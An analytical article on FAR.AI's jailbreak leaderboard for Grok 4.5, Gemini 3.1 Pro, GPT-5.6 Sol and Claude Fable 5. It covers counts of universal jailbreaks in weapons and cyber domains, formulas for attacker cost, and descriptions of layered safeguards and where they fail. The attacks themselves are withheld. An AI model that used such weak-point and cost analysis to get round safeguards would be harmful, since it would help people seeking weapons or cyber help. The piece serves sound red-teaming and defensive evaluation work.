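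The correlation rests on only ten points, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 0.98. That interval is probably too narrow, because five of the points come from each model and are not independent. Both searches also used the same list of 67 techniques, so the expert could not have exposed a weakness that none of them reaches. We can't tell whether an attacker with new methods would find different weak points.

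Random testing is a good way for developers to find out which domains are weak but a poor way to judge how weak they are. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, fewer than one in 50 random attacks worked, while nearly half of the expert's attacks did. FAR.AI thinks even more attacks would work if a tester designed them for one model or domain, since some techniques helped only in certain domains.

### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

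FAR.AI tested both versions of Grok. In the expert-guided search, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell from 10 in the earlier version to 0 in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more in each of the other four domains. It also had more universal jailbreaks overall in the random search.

The improvement in biology is unlikely to be chance. FAR.AI used the same attacks on both versions. If the two were equally well protected, the chance of all ten differences going in the same direction would be about 1 in 500. This calculation assumes the ten attacks were independent, but they probably shared some techniques, so a single new filter or round of training might have stopped them all. FAR.AI's results do not show whether SpaceXAI changed the model or the systems around it.

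The results in the other domains are more worrying for SpaceXAI, because its new model was not noticeably harder to misuse for chemical, nuclear, explosive or cyber attacks. The test settings probably do not explain this. FAR.AI let Grok 4.5 write longer replies than Grok 4.3, but few replies had reached the shorter limit.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in either search for Anthropic's and OpenAI's older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It tried 1,500 attacks in each of five domains on four models (these two and their successors), and none of the 30,000 combinations passed. The gap between the companies therefore existed before their newest models came out.

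A model with a count of zero may still have given harmful answers, because these totals exclude attacks below the 75% mark. An attacker who needs one missing step in a complicated plan might need much less than a universal jailbreak. Gleave said that such narrow attacks may get too little attention, although the extra work they require deters many people.

### What the models answered without a jailbreak

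Without any attack, the models refused nearly all the requests. The table shows how many of the 36 technical requests in each domain each model answered at least once in ten tries.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explosives | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
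| Cyber | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who simply repeated a question could therefore get harmful technical help from Grok 4.5 on about one request in 12, or about one in five in the radiological and nuclear domain. The chance on any single try may have been much lower, because a request counted as a success if even one of ten replies was harmful.

Some of the 15 could be grading errors, since the graders had ten chances per request to pass a harmless reply by mistake. But such mistakes must have been rare. If the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of replies, as they did in the human check, they would have passed at least one reply for about 37 of the 180 requests even if the model always refused. They did so for at most one request with each of the other three models, so Grok 4.5's higher number probably reflects a real difference.

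This baseline is far too low to explain the universal jailbreaks. In Grok 4.5's worst domain, repeating the question produced harmful answers to 7 of 72 requests, including the plain requests. To count as universal, an attack had to produce harmful answers to 54, with only one try at each.

All four models refused every plain request, meaning one with an openly harmful aim, in 7,200 attempts without a jailbreak. Gleave said that once FAR.AI added a jailbreak, these requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones. This surprised Labenz, who had expected obvious malice to be much easier to catch.

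Gleave suggested that developers may see little point in protecting against stated intent, because an attacker can rephrase the question and leave the intent out. Less charitably, he said, they may have missed an easy improvement. A person can hide the purpose of a single narrow question much more easily than that of a long project, in which they might ask how to make a substance and later how to keep the police from noticing. As people use models for longer projects, the ability to recognise a harmful purpose under pressure should become more valuable.

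### What FAR.AI published and what it withheld

FAR.AI published the counts, the grading method and its error rates, the cost calculations and a general description of its techniques. It withheld the attacks themselves, and some of its charts identify techniques only by number. It did print two examples of successful attacks, one on Gemini 3.1 Pro in chemistry and one on Grok 4.5 in cyber, with the jailbreak removed and the harmful replies shortened. Google and SpaceXAI privately received the unredacted versions.

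Governments, institutes and researchers can request the full report through a form that asks for their name, organisation and intended use, and FAR.AI decides who gets access. FAR.AI completed the tests before it sent the report to the developers, so the counts don't reflect any fixes the report prompted.

Because the attacks are withheld, readers of the public version can redo the arithmetic and question the method, but can't rerun the 63 or 385 attacks to see whether they work. The secrecy seems reasonable because the attacks are reusable by definition, and publishing even one would let any reader use it on most of a domain's questions. But the protection is only partial, because according to FAR.AI's launch post, someone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks with about fifteen minutes of searching online.

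FAR.AI also wrote that it had held some attacks back, so its testers presumably know of methods that none of the four models faced in July. This is another reason the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't prove that no universal jailbreak exists.

An independent researcher would have had a harder time reporting the same findings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper describes reporting channels that differ between companies, non-disclosure agreements that keep weaknesses from the public, and companies' incentive to play down what outsiders find. Researchers may also face legal risk, because testing for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies and the usual protections for security research often exclude jailbreaks.

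FAR.AI has working relationships with several developers, but it has run into some of the same trouble. Gleave said that one company would treat a universal jailbreak as an emergency, while another replied that fixing it was not on its roadmap. He said the two might swap positions on a different finding. He wants developers to publish their criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, so that outsiders can see where the companies disagree.

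## How the dollar figures were calculated

FAR.AI published two estimates of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The $58 and $278 in the headlines are average costs, calculated by dividing the money FAR.AI spent on a model in the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The second estimate, the screen-and-confirm cost, assumes an attacker who tests attacks cheaply first and stops at the first one that proves reliable. This estimate is higher for both models in nearly every case. The figure of more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the second method, so FAR.AI's headline chart shows two different measures together.

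### The average cost

Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks shows roughly how much FAR.AI spent.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in the random search | 63 | 18 |
| Average cost | $58 | $278 |
| Total spending (the two rows above multiplied) | About $3,650 | About $5,000 |
| Spending per attack tested (total ÷ 1,000) | $3.65 | $5.00 |
| Spending per request, at most (total ÷ 40,000) | $0.09 | $0.13 |

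The last row is a maximum because every attack faced 40 requests in the first stage, and the promising ones then faced more.

The average cost is also what someone should expect to pay if they pick attacks at random from FAR.AI's list, test them as FAR.AI did, and stop at the first success. About one attack in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, and 16 attacks at $3.65 each cost $58. About one in 56 worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where each attack cost $5.

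How much an attacker would spend before succeeding depends partly on luck. A budget of $300 pays for about 82 attacks on Grok, and fewer than one attacker in 100 would spend it all without success. The same budget pays for 60 attacks on Gemini, where about a third of attackers would fail.

The Gemini figure is also less certain because it comes from only 18 successes. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate translates into an average cost of roughly $180 to $450, compared with $46 to $73 for Grok. Grok's whole range is below $300, but Gemini's extends above it, so "under $300" is only a best estimate for Gemini's average cost.

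### How API prices affect the result

The dollar figures for the two models differ partly because their makers charge different prices. These were the list prices, in dollars per million tokens, when FAR.AI ran its test.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |

The Grok prices come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Gemini prices are those Google lists for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Anthropic announced the Fable 5 prices when it launched the model. The GPT-5.6 Sol prices come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

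Gemini's average cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times Grok's because FAR.AI spent about 1.4 times as much testing Gemini and found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks for Grok. If FAR.AI had spent the same amount on Gemini as on Grok, Gemini's average would have been about $203.

A larger price difference would have distorted the comparison more. If SpaceXAI had charged what Anthropic charges for Fable 5, Grok's average cost would have been $290 to $480 with the same safeguards.

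Prices have also changed since July. On August 21, OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol to a promotional price of $4 for input and $20 for output, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes as reductions of 20% and 33%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. When a measure is based on API prices, a model counts as easier to attack whenever its maker cuts the price, so comparisons between editions of the leaderboard will need to allow for price changes.

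### The $24 figure for cyber

FAR.AI also calculated an average cost for each domain by dividing the money it spent there by the number of qualifying attacks. For Grok 4.5 in cyber, the average was $24 per attack.

Timm and colleagues explain that a jailbreak that works in three domains counts once in each domain's figure but only once overall. A domain's figure can therefore be lower than the overall average. Suppose FAR.AI had spent $700 in each of two domains and found 20 jailbreaks in each, with 10 of them working in both. Each domain's average cost would be $35 per jailbreak, but the overall average would be about $47 because the total of $1,400 would cover only 30 different jailbreaks.

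Another reason is that the overall average includes what FAR.AI spent on biology, where it found no universal jailbreaks for Grok, so it tends to be higher than the cost in a domain where many attacks work.

For someone planning a cyberattack, $24 is the more relevant figure because they wouldn't need to test questions about explosives. But someone interested only in biology could have run all 1,000 random attacks without finding a universal jailbreak.

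### The screen-and-confirm cost

Timm and colleagues made a second estimate because a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, not hundreds, and because the average cost counts ten minor variations of one idea as ten separate discoveries.

The second estimate assumes that an attacker who cares about one domain goes through the attacks in random order:

1. The attacker tries an attack on 8 requests and drops it unless at least 4 succeed.
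2. The attacker tests each surviving attack on more requests, 103 in all including the first 8, and stops if at least 75% succeed. Otherwise the attacker moves on to the next attack.

FAR.AI did not carry out the second step as described. Its test has only 72 requests per domain, so it used each attack's measured success rate to calculate how likely the attack would be to pass. The expected cost is:

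cost = *c* × [*K*₁ + *s* × (*K* − *K*₁)] × (*V* ÷ *W*) × (*N*₁ ÷ *N*₂)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c* | Average price of one attempt, based on the tokens used and the model's API price |
| *K*₁ | Number of requests in the screening step (8) |
| *K* | Number of requests in the confirmation step (103) |
| *s* | Average chance that an attack passes the screening step |
| *V* | Number of attacks tested in the domain |
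| *W* | Expected number of those attacks that would pass both steps |
| *N*₁ | Effective number of working attacks, ignoring how similar they are |
| *N*₂ | Effective number of working attacks after a discount for similarity |

The part in square brackets is the average number of requests used for each attack. *V* ÷ *W* is the average number of attacks the attacker has to try, and *N*₁ ÷ *N*₂ raises the cost when the working attacks resemble one another.

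For example, suppose an attempt costs $0.09, one attack in ten passes the screening step, and 30 attacks out of 1,000 would pass both steps. Each attack then takes 17.5 requests and costs $1.58 on average. The attacker needs about 33 attacks, which cost about $53 in total. If the correction for similarity is 3, the estimate rises to about $158.

### Why the attacker needs 103 requests

The confirmation step is long because an attack that works 65% of the time can easily reach 75% on a short test. FAR.AI chose the number of requests with a standard formula:

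*K* = [(*z*₁ × √(*τ*(1 − *τ*)) + *z*₂ × √((*τ* + *δ*)(1 − *τ* − *δ*))) ÷ *δ*]², rounded up

Here *τ* is the 75% threshold and *δ* is a margin of 10 percentage points. The attacker wants an 80% chance of accepting an attack whose true success rate is 85%, with only a 5% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 75%. The normal distribution gives *z*₁ = 1.645 for the 5% and *z*₂ = 0.842 for the 80%.

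The first term is 1.645 × 0.433 = 0.712, and the second is 0.842 × 0.357 = 0.301. Dividing their sum, 1.013, by 0.10 and squaring the result gives about 102.6, which rounds up to 103.

But FAR.AI used a lower pass mark than this calculation requires. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting an attack that works 75% of the time to 5%, the attacker would have to require about 85 successes out of 103. FAR.AI's cost formula requires only 78, which such an attack would reach nearly half the time. The cost estimate therefore covers a stricter test than the one applied. An attacker satisfied with the looser test could use fewer requests and spend less.

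FAR.AI also adjusted the success rates before calculating an attack's chance of passing. It treated attacks that worked at most 50% of the time as useless and those that worked at least 90% of the time as perfect. Between those points, the adjusted rate rises in a straight line from 30% to 100%. The chance of passing the confirmation step then rises sharply around the threshold, from about 1% for an attack measured at 70% to 37% at 75% and 97% at 80%.

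### The correction for near-duplicates

FAR.AI measured how similar two attacks are by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either one, after excluding techniques that every attack uses. An overlap of 0 means the two attacks share no other techniques, and 1 means they use exactly the same ones.

Each attack also has a weight, *w*, which is its chance of passing both steps. *N*₁ is the total weight squared, divided by the sum of the squared weights. *N*₂ has the same numerator, but its denominator is the sum, over every pair of attacks, of the product of the two weights and the pair's overlap. More overlap makes *N*₂ smaller and the estimated cost higher.

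If all the working attacks have equal weight and every pair has the same overlap, the correction simplifies to:

*N*₁ ÷ *N*₂ = 1 + (number of working attacks − 1) × overlap

With an overlap of 0.2, the correction is 2.8 for 10 working attacks and 6.8 for 30. Tripling the number of working attacks would reduce the estimated cost by only about 19%, so the correction makes a very weak model look more like a moderately weak one.

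Similarity between working attacks probably should not raise the attacker's costs. The calculation assumes that the attacker tries attacks in random order, so the time to the first success depends on how many attacks work, not on how similar they are. Twenty working attacks in a pool of 1,000 are just as easy to find if they are nearly identical. Similarity matters more to the developer, who might be able to block all 20 with one repair. It also makes the estimate less certain, because FAR.AI learns less about a model from 20 variations of one idea than from 20 different ideas.

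### How the two estimates differ

This table gives the screen-and-confirm cost in each domain, along with FAR.AI's figures for an attacker who skips screening and tries every attack on all 103 requests.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with screening | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, no screening | $719 | >$14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
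| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening | $3,300 | >$14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro "each broke for under $300". The screen-and-confirm figures in this table support that claim for Grok in four domains but not for Gemini in any. Without screening, the claim isn't true of either model. FAR.AI based its claim about Gemini on the $278 average cost, which counts a jailbreak that works in any domain.

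Screening reduces the cost by a factor of about 5 to 11, depending on the model and domain, because most attacks fail early. These savings imply that the attacker sends an average of about 10 to 22 requests per attack, instead of 103.

By the second estimate, breaking Gemini costs two to three times as much as breaking Grok in each of the four domains, a smaller gap than the 4.8 times given by the average cost. We would expect the gap to shrink, because the correction for near-duplicates raises the cost most where many attacks work.

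Which of Grok's domains is weakest also depends on the estimate used. Cyber is the cheapest of the four by average cost, at $24, but the most expensive by the screen-and-confirm estimate, at $206. Timm and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The price per attempt can't be the reason, because it affects both estimates in the same way.

FAR.AI tried each attack on at least 8 cyber requests. Trying each on 103 would raise the $24 average to at most about $309 (24 × 103 ÷ 8). FAR.AI's figure for an attacker who skips screening is $954, so by this rough calculation, the corrections for similar and borderline attacks at least tripled the cost. The increase may be this large because Grok's cyber jailbreaks resemble one another more than those in other domains, or because more of them have success rates close to 75%. Neither would make the public safer from cyber misuse, so the higher figure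 is not good evidence that Grok protects against cyber misuse better than chemistry misuse.

### How much the assumptions matter

Timm and colleagues recalculated the screen-and-confirm cost with different settings. For each model, they took the median cost across its five domains, using the lower bound for biology. This table shows some of the results for screening steps of different lengths.

| Requests in the screening step | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
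|---|---|---|
| 0 (no screening) | $925 | $3,300 |
| 1 | $129 | $323 |
| 2 | $177 | $452 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 |
| 8 (FAR.AI's choice) | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

An attacker can save money by screening each attack on three requests instead of eight. Three is the only number FAR.AI tried that brings Gemini's median cost below $300. Screening on two requests works worse than screening on one because an attack needs only one success to pass either screen, so more weak attacks pass with two. Beyond about five requests, the cost of screening starts to outweigh the savings.

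Requiring more successes before keeping an attack also saves money at first. With eight requests, an attacker who keeps any attack that succeeds once would spend a median of $313 on Grok and $901 on Gemini. Requiring six successes reduces the medians to $120 and $325.

The number of requests in the confirmation step depends on how precise the attacker wants to be. A margin of 5 percentage points instead of 10 would require 441 requests, while a margin of 20 points would require 21. The cost is roughly proportional to the number of requests, so this choice alone could make the dollar figures several times higher or lower.

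Raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60% to 90% lowers the estimated cost, even though fewer attacks qualify. The formula requires 142 requests to confirm an attack at 60% but only 25 at 90%, and this saving outweighs the cost of the extra searching. The dollar figure therefore depends partly on how much proof the attacker wants that a jailbreak works, not only on how hard one is to find.

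The adjustment to the success rates made almost no difference. In all of these tests, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring about FAR.AI's choice of settings but unsurprising, because every calculation uses the same attack results and any sensible formula will rank a model with no universal jailbreaks as safer. Finding out whether the ranking would hold against a different set of attacks would require running them.

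### The lower bound of $14,200

The formula can't give a cost when no attack works, because it would divide by zero. In those cases, FAR.AI calculated the highest success rate reasonably consistent with finding no working attack.

If a share *r* of all possible attacks work, the chance of 1,000 random attacks all failing is (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. That is the 95% limit, and the 3 gives the rule of three its name. At that rate, an attacker would need about 334 attacks on average to find one that works. At 103 requests each, that is about 34,400 attempts, so $14,200 works out to about $0.41 per attempt.

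That price is hard to reconcile with the other results. FAR.AI gives the same lower bound for all twelve combinations of model and domain where it found nothing: all five domains for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By FAR.AI's own formula, the bound should vary with each model's price per attempt, and Fable 5's output tokens cost more than eight times as much as Grok's. Timm and colleagues do not explain why the bounds are identical. The most likely reason is that they used one price per attempt for all twelve.

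If so, the bound is probably much too high for Grok and Gemini in biology. FAR.AI spent at most $0.09 per attempt on Grok and $0.13 on Gemini, averaged over all domains. At those prices, the bounds would be about $3,100 and $4,300.

A price of $0.41 is more plausible for the other two models. With the same number of tokens, an attempt that cost $0.13 on Gemini would cost about $0.31 on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least $0.52 on Claude Fable 5. The true prices could be much lower, though, if those models mostly gave short refusals.

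A second problem affects the comparison more. The bound is $14,200 whether or not the attacker uses a screening step, which suggests that FAR.AI counted the cost of all 103 requests in both cases. An attacker who screens would drop most attacks after eight requests. If nearly every attack failed the screening step, the published formula, at $0.41 per attempt, would give a bound of about $1,100.

The fairest comparison uses the cost to an attacker who skips screening, because both figures then include 103 requests per attack. By that measure, jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least 15 to 20 times as much as jailbreaking Grok in its four weak domains, and at least 2 to 7 times as much as jailbreaking Gemini.

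FAR.AI compared $14,200 with $58 to conclude in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that costs varied by "more than a hundredfold." The calculations don't establish a gap that large, though the real gap could be that large or larger, since no amount of spending can find an attack that doesn't exist.

Timm and colleagues also overstate the result when they write that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this amount if a jailbreak exists. The $14,200 is an average for someone choosing attacks at random from FAR.AI's list. Even if the success rate were exactly 0.3%, about one attacker in ten would find a working attack within the first 35 tried, for about $1,500. Someone using other methods might pay much more or much less.

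### What the figures leave out

All these figures cover only the cost of sending requests to the model. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that the cost was less than $300 "in API credits". The calculations assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's list of techniques and the software that combines them. Timm and colleagues say the figures are useful for comparing models but don't show what an attack would cost someone without those tools.

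The attacker also has to judge the replies. FAR.AI used a second AI model for this, but the screen-and-confirm formula includes only the price of the model under attack. Someone without a reliable automatic grader would have to read hundreds of answers and recognise which were useful.

Labour could easily cost more than the API credits. In an undated talk about earlier models, Davies reported that the working time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. At $50 an hour, 7 hours of work would cost $350, more than either headline figure. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that finding a universal jailbreak in the best-protected models takes his team weeks. For those models, an expert's time may be a better guide to difficulty than the $14,200 bound.

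The figures also leave out the cost of account bans. At FAR.AI's success rates, finding one universal jailbreak would take an average of at least 640 harmful requests on Grok and 2,200 on Gemini, which gives the provider many chances to notice. Bans add little to the cost at present because a banned user can open another account. Gleave suggested that companies could require a deposit, for example $500, before giving access to their latest models. If an attacker lost that deposit once, the cost of jailbreaking Grok would rise from $58 to $558 without any change to its filters.

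A skilled attacker would spend less than the headline figures, which come only from the random search. The expert did better, with 77% of attacks working on Grok and 46% on Gemini. An attacker who had the expert's list and tried each attack on all 360 requests, without screening, would spend about $43 per universal jailbreak on Grok and $100 on Gemini. This assumes $0.09 per attempt on Grok and $0.13 on Gemini. These are rough estimates, because the expert's attacks may have produced longer and more expensive replies. Screening on a few requests first would reduce the cost further, especially for an attacker interested in only one domain.

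Skilled attackers can also adapt an attack to the model's replies. This uses more API credits, so it might cost more than random search against a weak model but less against a strong one.

Only the first person to find a jailbreak pays for the search. Anyone who gets a working jailbreak from someone else pays only for their own questions, which would be around ten cents each on Grok or Gemini.

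## Why Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have layered defences (also called defence in depth), so an attack has to get past several safeguards that work in different ways. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results in their test to more than a year of work on such defences, and the companies' own documents mostly support that explanation. But FAR.AI tested each company's safeguards as a whole, so its results can't show which layer stopped a given attack.

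### How layered defence works

Suppose someone wants instructions for making a chemical weapon. They write the request in a code and ask for the answer in the same code. In a fully layered system, the request meets five safeguards:

1. An input filter checks the request before the model sees it. This is the cheapest place to stop an attack, and it works well on plainly worded requests. The filter may not recognise a coded one, though, and it can miss a plan spread over several messages unless it checks the whole conversation.
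2. The developer has trained the model to refuse. The model must decode the request to answer it, so it may recognise what the filter missed. But it is also trained to follow the user's instructions, and attackers exploit that with pressure or false claims of authority.
3. A monitor checks the model's reasoning, which users often can't see in full. The decoded request may appear there in plain language, even if the final answer would be in code.
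4. Another monitor checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word. Certain patterns tend to accompany harmful answers, and rewording the request may not remove them.
5. An output filter checks the answer. It can catch dangerous information drawn out by an innocent-looking question, but a coded answer may get past it.

Timm and colleagues recommend all of these layers. They think monitoring the reasoning is particularly useful because developers don't have to train a model to follow users' style instructions in its reasoning. For the second layer, they recommend training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and to reason about any conflict between them before it acts. They also want developers to test combinations of attack techniques, since a model may resist each technique alone but fail when an attacker combines them.

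Cognitive Revolution reported that FAR.AI's Adam Gleave was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending models against misuse. He has become more optimistic because of reasoning models, the monitoring of reasoning and internal states, and the strong results from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025 and deployed them with Claude Opus 4 that May. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what a classifier should block and allow. Anthropic trains the classifier on examples created from these rules, so it can change what the classifier covers by rewriting the rules and retraining. A second version, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in January 2026. Timm and colleagues cite it as an example of monitoring a model's activations.

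Claude Fable 5 kept the existing classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it also has new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry more broadly, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic said in its launch post that it was no longer sure a narrow bioweapons filter was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and the model had become better at real scientific work.

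Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past them may reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

Anthropic handled blocked requests differently in its apps and its API. In the apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told about the switch. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak in Opus 4.8 either. Through the API, the default was to block the request and return a reason. FAR.AI used the API, so its blocked requests probably got no answer.

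Some of Anthropic's defences work after the conversation is over. The company keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI deployed a layered system in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described a more developed version. Its main parts are:

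- Refusal training. OpenAI trains the model to refuse separately from its biology and chemistry classifiers, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.
- Activation classifiers, new in GPT-5.6 Sol and its smaller sibling Terra. If the model's activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the reply while a second check decides whether to block it.
- A two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a separate reasoning model then judges whether the content is too dangerous to show.
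- Account enforcement. OpenAI can restrict or ban users who repeatedly seek dangerous help.

The filters are separate enough from GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI could switch them off for SecureBio, which wanted to measure the model's biology knowledge.

In one of OpenAI's own tests, these outer layers provided almost all the protection. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%, and after OpenAI made further repairs, it completed none.

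Layers help most when they miss different requests. If one check misses 10% of harmful requests and a second independently misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If both miss the same requests, the second adds nothing. OpenAI reports how many harmful cases its monitor caught in a deliberately difficult test, and the last column below shows what two independent checks would have caught.

| | Check on the prompt | Check on the answer | Whole system | If the two checks were independent |
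|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

If all the figures in a row describe the same cases, and the whole system catches a case when either check does, then the two checks overlap heavily. This is especially true in cybersecurity, where checking the prompt as well as the answer adds less than one percentage point. The other layers therefore matter more than readers might expect from the number of checks.

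The card also has some evidence in favour of monitoring the model's reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether monitors could catch GPT-5.6 Sol secretly doing something unwanted during an ordinary task. Monitors that could see the reasoning were much more reliable than those that saw only the model's actions. A user's jailbreak is a different problem, but there too the reasoning can contain signs of misuse that are missing from the finished output.

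### What Google and SpaceXAI have published

Google's public account of Gemini 3.1 Pro is less detailed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the previous model, lists cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information among the risks that Google tracks. Google released a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. A summary by ConductAtlas says that Google did extra cyber testing because the previous model had reached an alert threshold, and that protections remained active in both areas. The commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* complained that Google gave only a quick summary of its safety test results.

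SpaceXAI has described its safeguards mainly in documents on earlier models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes refusal training and input filters for certain subjects, including biological and chemical weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) reports that the input filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. The same card mentions real-time safety monitoring as something the company might still explore. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using such monitoring.

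xAI's own tests made Grok look much safer than FAR.AI's did. In the April card, jailbreaks in the user's message led Grok 4.20 to break the rules only 1% or 2% of the time. FAR.AI tested a later model with different attacks, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a low score on a company's own attacks may say little about how a model will do against someone else's.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) may explain another result. It calls training models to decline requests that show "clear intent" to commit seriously harmful crimes the company's most basic safeguard. All 15 of the requests that Grok 4.5 answered without a jailbreak came from FAR.AI's technical set, which leaves the purpose unstated. A policy based on clear intent could easily miss them.

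The trade publication Forkast reported that SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 with no model card or safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI now has a *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, with chapters on capabilities and safeguards in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

### What the providers' filters blocked

To measure one layer directly, FAR.AI sent its harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how many the provider's system blocked before the model wrote an answer. Each cell below gives the block rate for the technical requests first and the plainer ones second.

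| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 38.9% / 38.9% | 2.8% / 0% | 2.8% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Biological | 80.6% / 83.3% | 97.2% / 100% | 80.6% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8% / 8.3% | 0% / 0% | 19.9% / 2.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Explosives | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 100% / 100% |
| Cyber | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 80.6% / 94.4% | 100% / 100% |

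The pattern fits what the companies have published. Grok's filters worked mostly on biology and partly on chemistry, the two weapons subjects xAI had named. GPT-5.6 Sol's worked on biology and cybersecurity, two of OpenAI's priorities. Gemini's filter blocked no cyber requests, so any cyber protections Google had must have worked outside that filter.

Fable 5's results in the nuclear and explosives domains are harder to explain, because Anthropic's list of new classifiers includes neither subject. The chemistry classifier may be broad enough to cover explosives, and Anthropic may have other filters for nuclear content.

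Universal jailbreaks were less common where filters were strong. In nine of the 20 combinations of four models and five domains, the filter blocked more than 80% of both kinds of request. The random search found no universal jailbreak in any of those nine, but found them in eight of the other eleven.

This doesn't prove that the filters stopped the attacks. A company that builds a good biology filter has probably also put more effort into training its model to refuse biology requests. FAR.AI also measured the filters on unmodified requests, while many jailbreaks change the wording to get past them. Grok 4.5's filter blocked 38.9% of unmodified chemistry requests. If it had blocked the same share during an attack, the attack could have succeeded on at most about 61% of requests, well below the 75% needed for a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for chemistry, so the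 filter must have missed many requests during those attacks that it would normally have blocked.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest evidence that input filtering doesn't fully explain why these models held. Its system blocked under 3% of the chemistry requests at the API level, about the same as Gemini's, and few of the requests about explosives or nuclear material. FAR.AI still found no universal jailbreak for it in any of these domains, but found them for Gemini in all three.

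In chemistry, OpenAI's later layers could explain the difference, because the activation classifiers and the two-stage monitor can stop an answer after the model has begun writing it. They are less likely to explain the results for nuclear material and explosives. OpenAI describes the two-stage monitor as covering biology and chemistry, and cybersecurity, so a question about a nuclear device might never reach its second stage. Refusal training probably mattered more there. Google and SpaceXAI also train their models to refuse, but FAR.AI's results suggest that OpenAI's training resists these attacks better.

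To measure how much each layer contributes, a tester would have to repeat the attacks with one layer switched off at a time. Only the developers, or outsiders they give special access to, can do that.

Both models held only in the sense that none of FAR.AI's static attacks counted as a universal jailbreak. Attackers who adapt to a model's replies, or who know how its filters work, can do better than a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI says that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse.

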